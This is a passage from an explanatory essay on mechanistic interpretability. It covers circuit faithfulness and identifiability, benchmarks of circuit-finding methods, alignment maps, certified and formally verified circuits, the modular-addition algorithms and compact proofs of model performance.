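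A circuit that always scored 1% below the network would fail the equivalence test because it would lose every comparison, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Failing the independence test is more serious, because it means the rest of the network still contains information relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues' own completeness test supports the same conclusion.

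Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections, so it is certainly not an arbitrary selection. But they could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. The arrows for those connections may stand for real causal relations, but those relations make little difference to the behaviour the diagram is supposed to explain.

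### How well do circuit-finding methods work?

Searching for a circuit by hand is slow, and several methods now automate it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared them on a shared benchmark of four tasks and five networks. Their measure of faithfulness subtracts the score that remains when everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (network's score − score with everything ablated)

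They used each method to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a network's connections to all of them. One of their two measures, the *circuit-model distance*, is roughly the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best.

They also trained a network to contain a known circuit. For this network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

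| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once, from how the output responds to small changes. The two IG versions make the estimate more accurate by repeating it at several points between the original and replacement values. EAP-IG-inputs did best on average over all the tasks and both measures.

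Patching each connection directly measures what the other methods estimate, yet it did badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can misjudge what happens when many change together, as can the estimates.

The last column matters most for clause (b), because it is the only one where we know which arrows are right. The best method scored 0.81 there, which is useful but far from perfect. The near-perfect results in the first two columns concern behaviour, and they are also less impressive than they look because the measure weights circuit sizes by the share of connections they contain. Circuits with under 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range it averages over, so a method could score well even if all its circuits small enough to draw were poor.

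Wang and colleagues' circuit is incomplete, so it can't serve as a fully known answer. It is also a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit, which names the main classes of attention head and cites published work, wrongly crediting that work to Anthropic. An agent that reports the right heads may therefore have recalled them rather than found them.

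The benchmark also tests methods for finding an algorithm's individual variables in a network, rather than whole circuits. Methods that use the algorithm to search for a direction in activation space did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues tested whether networks store a carried 1. Even in Llama-3.1's best layer, the network's output matched the algorithm's after only 65% of swaps. Either the search missed the variable, or the network doesn't add the way children learn to at school.

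### Showing that a part matters and showing what it does

An ablation can establish that a head matters without revealing its job. Hu and colleagues make this distinction the third of five principles for inferring mechanisms:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present in a network from information the network uses.
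3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Work out how the roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, and reconsider the choice of unit.

They add a preliminary principle, that every such inference depends on how researchers take their measurements. Miller and colleagues' results are a clear example.

The songbird experiment described earlier illustrates the third principle. Silencing the brain region showed that it is connected to singing, but not what it contributes. The birds recovered after permanent damage to the region, which counts against the obvious guess that it produces the song.

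Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a part's role by stating what it is supposed to do and deriving predictions that differ from a rival account's. Wang and colleagues did this for the duplicate-token and induction heads, which might have been sending either the repeated name or its position. Altering the position in these heads' output had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%. So the heads matter to this task mainly because they signal where the repeated name was.

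For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced part of the motor cortex in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity soon recovered. When they silenced both hemispheres, it didn't recover in time for the movement. Either side can apparently maintain the activity and restore it in the other. The researchers needed both results to discover this. Similarly, removing only the name movers from the network would not show what it does when their backups are gone too.

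### Unstated assumptions

Each of these inferences depends on assumptions that a paper may not mention. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. They argue that researchers who make causal claims should, as economists already do, state such assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false.

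Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section setting out its assumptions. This is weak evidence that such sections are missing, because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal them. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and the coders often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. A smaller audit searched the main texts of ten papers and also found no dedicated sections, but six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part.

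The audit codes the paper by Wang and colleagues as having no test that could have refuted its claim, but the completeness test could have, and they reported that the circuit failed it. Lin and Liu are right, however, that a good faithfulness score can't replace an argument that no other pathway contributes. By their count, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated such a score as causal support without stating what else has to be true.

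### Which causal claims do patching and ablation support?

A single patch or ablation supports only the claim that changing this component in this way changed this score on these inputs. If the score does not change, the experiment supports even less, because another component may have compensated.

Showing that an arrow stands for a causal relation requires path patching or a similarly selective method, and a check that the patched values are ones the network normally produces. In the indirect-object circuit, the arrow with the strongest support runs from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Patching that path alone changes where the name movers attend, and Makelov and colleagues separately located the signal the path carries. These experiments have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to both be misleading in the same way. The arrow still applies only to the contrast the researchers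 tested, "Mary" rather than "John".

A label such as "name mover" also needs evidence about what the head does. Wang and colleagues showed that when these heads attend to a name, that name is almost always among the five tokens they promote most, which is rarely true of other heads. This is evidence that the heads copy names, whereas a drop in the score after ablation would be consistent with many other roles.

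The hardest claim to support is that a missing arrow makes no difference. Clause (b) doesn't strictly require this, since it covers only the dependencies a model includes. The main arrows in the indirect-object diagram therefore satisfy it, provided we read the diagram as a partial account. But a circuit claim says that these 26 heads *are* the mechanism, which implies that the connections left out of the diagram make no difference. Wang and colleagues' own completeness test counts against that claim.

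## Can several different explanations pass the same tests?

More than one circuit could pass every test described so far. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the right data would single it out. If an experiment shows only that two numbers add up to 10, more data of the same kind will never show whether they are 4 and 6 or 3 and 7. Likewise, if two incompatible circuit explanations meet all the criteria, meeting them doesn't establish that either one is the mechanism.

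### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where several explanations pass the same tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations built from simple logic gates such as AND and OR.

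Their first search started with circuits. They ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates consistently with the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

An invented network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two readings:

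h₁ = a + b

h₂ = 2a + 2b − 1, or zero if that is negative

output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each hidden neuron has a low, a middle and a high value. It computes OR if only the low value counts as "off", and AND if only the high value counts as "on". XOR means "OR but not AND", so h₁ could be the OR gate and h₂ the AND gate, or the other way round, and both readings fit all four inputs.

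An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but insert the value of h₂ from a run on (0, 1). The output is −2, which we can count as 0. If h₂ is the AND gate, it stays off and the output should be 0. If h₂ is the OR gate, it turns on and the output should be 1. So the second reading, which treats h₂ as the OR gate, is wrong about what the neurons do, even though it fits every ordinary run.

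Méloux and colleagues' second search used this stricter test. They started with algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every intervention. They found 56 ways to compute XOR with suitable gates and tried two of them on the same network. Both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings.

Some of these mappings may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. If one neuron computes OR and a neuron in the next layer passes the value on, it is correct to locate OR at either neuron. But that doesn't explain how two different algorithms can fit the same network.

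The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, those with two neurons per hidden layer had a median of 38 in the circuit-first search and 8 in the algorithm-first search. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

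### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Those mappings assigned variables to plain groups of neurons. More flexible alignment maps make the problem far worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be fitted perfectly to any network that performs the task, given some mild assumptions:

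- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can;
- every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer, so no information about the input disappears;
- in each layer, there is some pattern of activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answers.

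These are reasonable assumptions for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every token in practice.

An alignment map converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. Researchers swap some of those numbers, then use the map to convert the result back into activations. Because activations vary continuously, there are far more possible activation patterns than inputs. The proof can therefore construct a map that makes *each* number on the new list encode the whole input.

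For example, we can test the algorithm S = a + b, output = S + c on the earlier network that adds three digits. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and insert the number assigned to S from a run on (4, 9, 5). The list now has a code for (4, 9, 5) in the place assigned to S and a code for (1, 2, 3) elsewhere. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the proof lets us choose which activations the map converts it into. The algorithm's answer is 4 + 9 + 3 = 16, so we choose activations that make the network output 16.

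A rival algorithm computes T = b + c and then outputs a + T. After the matching swap, it gives 1 + 9 + 5 = 15, so we can build another map that produces activations for 15. The network passes both tests however it actually adds, because the map does the calculation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

Checking whether the inserted activations look normal wouldn't reveal the trick, because the map can use a pattern almost identical to one from an ordinary run that ends in 16.

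Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. They trained small invertible networks as alignment maps for Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia networks with random weights, which can't do the task. But with linear maps, accuracy in the largest network they tested rose roughly as the network learned the task.

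However, the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. In another task, an algorithm that stores the first input stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, probably because the flexible maps weren't powerful enough. Testing on new names is a useful safeguard. Restricting maps to linear functions is another, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, which isn't always true.

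### How much does a circuit depend on the method?

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model. Researchers can check whether small changes in method lead to a different circuit, though, and they often do. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like an average from a survey. They measured how far two circuits overlap:

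overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

Repeating the circuit search on 100 new samples drawn from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, gave an average circuit overlap of 0.561 across three language models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, with newly generated prompts or paraphrases.

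Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, one circuit for choosing a later year had 10 connections and another had 28, with only three in common. Their outputs disagreed with the network's on 20% and 19% of prompts, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either. The overlap was even lower for the indirect-object task, but that result means less because the outputs of those circuits disagreed with the network's about 70% of the time.

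Part of the instability comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured a connection's effect exactly, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. A network may use a connection heavily for one sentence and hardly at all for another. The fast approximations that most researchers use add more noise. Méloux and colleagues note that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since more prompts or better estimates might eventually settle on one circuit.

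*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a more direct search for alternatives in language models. The method finds a circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections. It found largely distinct circuits that could each perform the same task faithfully. The paper argues that these circuits are all active in normal operation, so they aren't just backups.

That last claim needs separate evidence, because a search can assemble something that works in isolation but the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues, for example, found an effective direction even in an MLP with random weights. A better test would be to disable each circuit alone, and then both together, in the full network.

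Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that comparisons between networks also depend on the method. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some were ordinary networks, and others had most of their weights fixed at zero. The circuits of the two kinds of network barely overlapped when Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, sometimes little more than chance would predict, but the overlap was high when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads.

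But many heads had tied scores. Suppose 30 heads tie for first place in both networks, and the software always picks the ten with the lowest index numbers. The two lists will be identical, even though those ten scored no higher than the other 20. If we instead pick ten at random in each network, the lists will share about three heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

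Some of their other findings were more robust. In one sparse network, they identified components that belonged to the circuit for proofs with several rules but not to the circuits for single rules. Ablating these components reduced accuracy on the longer proofs but had little effect on the single-rule ones. This supports a claim about what the components do together, regardless of which heads appear in a top-ten list.

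### Do harder tasks leave fewer explanations?

Sheng and Fu also cite a more reassuring study by Tigges and colleagues (2024), which compared circuits across training and model sizes. Individual attention heads changed, but the algorithm and the types of component often stayed the same. Researchers may therefore be able to identify an algorithm reliably even when the list of heads varies, though they make a stronger claim when they draw a diagram that names particular heads.

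Cao and Yamins's *contravariance principle* also gives a theoretical reason to expect fewer alternatives in larger systems. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Almost any network can learn XOR, but far fewer designs can recognise thousands of kinds of object, so those that succeed should have more in common. If so, results from XOR may exaggerate the problem for real networks.

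Méloux and colleagues' experiments partly support this. When they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly between one function and four, but didn't change significantly after that. Larger networks had many more explanations for the same function, so the number depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. A language model as a whole has a very hard task, but researchers usually explain one small behaviour at a time, such as choosing between two names, and the rest of the network leaves plenty of room for alternative explanations.

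The principle limits how many different *networks* can do a task, whereas identifiability concerns how many *descriptions* fit one network. A harder task should reduce the number of circuits that can do it alone, but two researchers could still interpret the same circuit differently.

### What does a certified circuit guarantee?

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address one source of instability, the choice of examples. They delete each example with a fixed probability, run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a preset share of the runs. If it is neither present nor absent often enough, the method abstains and leaves it out.

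The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the set of examples, where one edit adds, removes or replaces an example. If p is the chance of deletion and τ is the required share, the number of edits is:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For images, Anani and colleagues normally use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The edited example is missing from 60% of the runs, so the edit can affect at most 40% of them. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs must therefore still appear in more than 55%.

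According to their theorem, a component's status stays the same after such an edit, but this arithmetic guarantees only that it keeps a majority. For example, if a method includes a component unless one particular photograph is in the set, adding that photograph cuts the component's share from 100% to 60%, well below the required 95%. Covering more edits also requires deleting more examples. The largest guarantee they report covers 59 edits, for which each run must delete about 99% of the examples.

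The method does produce smaller circuits. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small needed 13% of the connections to reach perfect accuracy, while the ordinary one needed 30%. The results for images are harder to interpret. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails isn't reproducing the network's behaviour. The score also counts only photographs of the circuit's own category, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would be 100% accurate.

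A certificate therefore shows that one method would keep favouring the same components if it were applied to slightly different examples. It doesn't show that another method would find them or that no other circuit could do the task. Anani and colleagues warn against reading certified circuits as complete accounts of a network's behaviour.

### A checklist for circuit claims

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to agree on standards for checking its claims and to keep reviewing papers after publication. As an example, they built a simple tool in which a language model reads an explanation and looks for evidence on ten points. These include whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, whether it works on new data, and whether the researchers compared it with a meaningless baseline.

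They tried the tool on a toy description of an indirect-object circuit, which passed eight of the ten checks. The description failed the two most directly related to identifiability because it didn't report whether the circuit stayed the same with different random seeds or when the search broke ties differently. Lan and colleagues say such omissions may mean that the circuit is only one of several equally plausible ones.

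The tool checks whether an explanation reports evidence, not whether the evidence is good, and Lan and colleagues don't regard the list as exhaustive. Passing all ten checks wouldn't rule out a rival explanation. A stricter checklist would require researchers to search for a second circuit with little overlap, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does, and to report how well that circuit performs.

### What population does a single network belong to?

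3M++ might help. It requires models to run on new inputs, which already counts against Sutter and colleagues' learned maps, because they failed on unfamiliar names. It also limits the maps to the strictest transform class that relates members of the target's population. For a monkey, that population is its species, but it's less obvious what population a trained network belongs to.

One option is a set of copies retrained from different random weights, like Thobani and colleagues' AlexNets. Fairly simple conversions related those networks well, so this choice would not justify a codebook. Applying these conversions to circuit claims takes an extra step, because they link two networks rather than an algorithm and a network. Researchers could fit an alignment map to one copy, translate a second copy's activations into the first copy's, and check whether the swaps still work. An algorithm that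 both copies use should pass this test, but a codebook should fail because it depends on the exact activations of one network and the translation is never exact.

However, retraining a large commercial language model several times would be extremely expensive. It would also change the claim being tested, because a circuit claim is about one specific network, and a retrained copy might do the same task in another way. If the algorithm failed to transfer to the copy, it could still be right about the original.

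Using saved versions from a single training run takes much less compute, but the choice among them is arbitrary. Two versions saved close together are nearly identical, so even a very strict conversion will relate them. An early version may not be able to do the task.

We could also treat the network as the only member of its population. The strictest conversion then leaves every activation unchanged, so each variable must have its own neurons. This requirement would wrongly reject the earlier example in which a + b was spread across two neurons.

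Retrained copies are the best choice where retraining is practical. But even a well-chosen transform class only rules out overly flexible maps. The 159 mappings for XOR used only groups of neurons, so they would pass a very strict rule. 3M++ also doesn't specify which prompts to sample or how to choose between explanations that pass the same tests.

### Can several explanations all be true?

Explanatory pluralists hold that the world is too complex for a single explanation, and that several can coexist if they have different purposes or leave out different details. For example, an account of a network in terms of attention heads doesn't compete with one in terms of an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they deliberately excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour to be explained and the kind of simplification. They also consider the pragmatic reply that uniqueness doesn't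 matter if an explanation helps people predict and control the network.

The pluralist reply works well for redundant circuits. If two circuits each contribute to a behaviour, as two kidneys each regulate the blood, a diagram of either one can be accurate, but neither circuit is *the* mechanism. An engineer who thought one was might disable it and wrongly expect the behaviour to stop.

The reply doesn't work when two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, as the two readings of the invented XOR network do. Two algorithms that both fit perfectly are a harder case. Interchange intervention accuracy tests each algorithm only on the neurons assigned to its own variables, so both can score perfectly without being compared on the same intervention. Researchers should look for an intervention where the algorithms' predictions differ. If there is none, the algorithms may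 be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as theories that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

Lan and colleagues describe a dispute between two peer-reviewed studies of how networks carry out operations on mathematical groups. The two accounts contradicted each other, so no one could consistently accept both as they stood. A third study resolved the dispute by finding that both were partly correct and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

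## Has any trained network been explained completely?

The best candidates for a complete explanation are small networks trained on a single task, because researchers can check them on every possible input. The most studied of these adds numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around after 112, as hours do after 12. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113, or 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned.

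### Addition as rotation

The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with two trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It scores each possible answer c with a third:

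cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, 100 has an angle of 140.2° and 50 has an angle of 70.1°, leaving out full turns. The first identity gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, and the second gives (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504. These are the coordinates of the point at 210.3°, the angle for 37.

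One frequency isn't enough, because 45 sits only 3.2° away from 37 on this circle. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. If all five count equally, three of the possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
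| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |

### The evidence for the algorithm

The first clue is in the weights. The embeddings of the 113 numbers contain waves at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of them. The weights that turn neuron activations into output scores reduce almost exactly to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies.

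The neurons' activations also fit, closely following cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) along those ten directions. A single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the output scores.

Ablations show that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than assigning equal probability to every answer.

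The agreement among these methods is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score. The account also helps explain the sudden jump, because the five frequencies already mattered to the network's performance on the training pairs well before its accuracy on other pairs rose. As Barez and colleagues note, though, researchers usually define such measures after analysing the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come.

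The 2023 account also left a step unexplained. The identities require multiplication, which a single neuron can't do. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier work described the neurons' inputs and outputs without explaining how the neurons transform one into the other. So in Craver's terms, the 2023 account was a mechanism sketch.

### The clock and the pizza

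In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in design seemed to produce a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. They called the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles, so it works inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 sit at 30° and 90°, and their midpoint lies at 60°. The midpoint of 8 and 8 lies at 240°, in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and doubling either midpoint's angle gives 120°, the position of 4.

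The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores reflects this weakness:

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the numbers approach opposite points.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. Their measure is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and near 1 if the difference doesn't affect it. A network with constant attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They also tested whether small changes to the two inputs' embeddings affected the output in the same way, as the pizza algorithm implies. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33%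 with ordinary attention.

Later work weakened the contrast. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fitted the full output of a supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. The network's neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Two numbers that are opposite at one frequency coincide at double that frequency, so the second wave helps in the cases where the pizza algorithm fails.

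They also explained the missing middle step, in which the neurons get the effect of multiplication by approximating an integral. The neurons for each frequency respond most strongly at different angles, spread roughly evenly around the circle. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the area under the curve is proportional to cos w(a + b − c).

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, in which remainders together identify a number. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder fits several numbers but only 10 fits both. Similarly, in the table above, frequency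 14 cannot separate 37 from 45, but frequency 35 can.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of networks and found that the signals entering the neurons were nearly indistinguishable between the two designs. With either kind of attention, these signals usually formed a filled disc, as averaging requires. The clock algorithm would produce a bare circle, and they conclude that the algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice".

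That conclusion comes from networks that add modulo 59, and it relies on a simplified description of each neuron, which the researchers tested and found accurate. Zhong and colleagues' measurements show that the networks' output scores can still differ. But the signals entering the neurons matter for clause (b), because they show where the combining happens. In 2023, good evidence from weights, activations and ablations could have supported a diagram with an arrow for multiplication by the attention heads. Two years later, networks of the same design seemed to average in the attention layer and do the rest in the neurons. The explanation still included the circles and the final scores, but its account of the step between them had changed.

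### Proofs as a test of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. Researchers who know how the network works should be able to skip most of the cases.

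Their networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts roughly 53% of its attention on the 50 and divides the rest among the three 49s.

One shorter proof uses the fact that the network is a sum of a few separate paths. If it answers correctly on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the more varied sequences related to them. Still shorter proofs use the head's preference for larger numbers, and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible. These are averages over 151 networks:

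| Proof | Calculations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and a minor path | 2 million | 28.3% |

Better understanding improved the bound even when it didn't make the proof longer. Some parts of the network barely change when one of the numbers changes, and without a step that uses this fact, the 70.2% bound falls to 34.9%. Bounds also tended to be tighter in networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed.

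The obstacle to scaling is that small unexplained terms add up. Suppose 100 terms each contribute either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 1 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a total of 10. In Gross and colleagues' networks, simplifying three sets of weights separately caused little real error, but the worst possible combination of the errors was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

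Yip and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they extended the method to neurons. The neurons' approximation of the integral was off by only 3% to 5%, but the short proof could only bound the error at 48% to 70%. They attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the neurons' rectangles overlap and leave gaps.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. The method is better for supporting an explanation than for rejecting one, since a loose bound may come from a clumsy proof rather than a wrong explanation. The theorem itself concerns only the network's accuracy. The claim that the network finds the largest number by attending to it and copying it is inferred from how much that idea shortened the proof.

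### Verifying a circuit

Proofs can also be about the circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays close to the whole network's throughout a continuous range of inputs:

|C(x) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the range

Here C is the circuit with everything outside it held fixed, N is the network, and δ is the largest difference allowed. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network that takes a single input, then use existing verification software to search for an input that makes the difference exceed δ. If the software proves that no such input exists, the circuit passes.

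They applied this to small image classifiers, with each range consisting of slight variations on a set of images. An ordinary search, which tests only sample images, produced circuits that often failed somewhere in the range:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout | Size, ordinary | Size, verified | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
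| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |

By construction, all the verified circuits hold throughout the range they were verified for. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found by the ordinary search, which takes under a second. Hadad and colleagues also verified circuits while letting the activations outside them vary, which addresses the complaint that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the values used to replace those activations. Current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

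Like Certified Circuits, this method doesn't rule out rival circuits, as Hadad and colleagues' own toy example shows. Its output combines six parts with XOR:

output = x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂)

Because anything XORed with itself is 0, the output always equals x₂. The first part alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. The second and fourth parts together are another, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) is also x₂. Both circuits would pass verification, although they share no parts and each needs all of its own.

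### Training networks to have simple circuits

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest networks, only about one in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a property over many neurons.

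They wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one while the rest of the network was fixed at its average values. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (*dense*) network that predicted code equally well.

In one task the network must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The entire circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel that a component reads or writes. It works in two steps:

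1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive signal favours a double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

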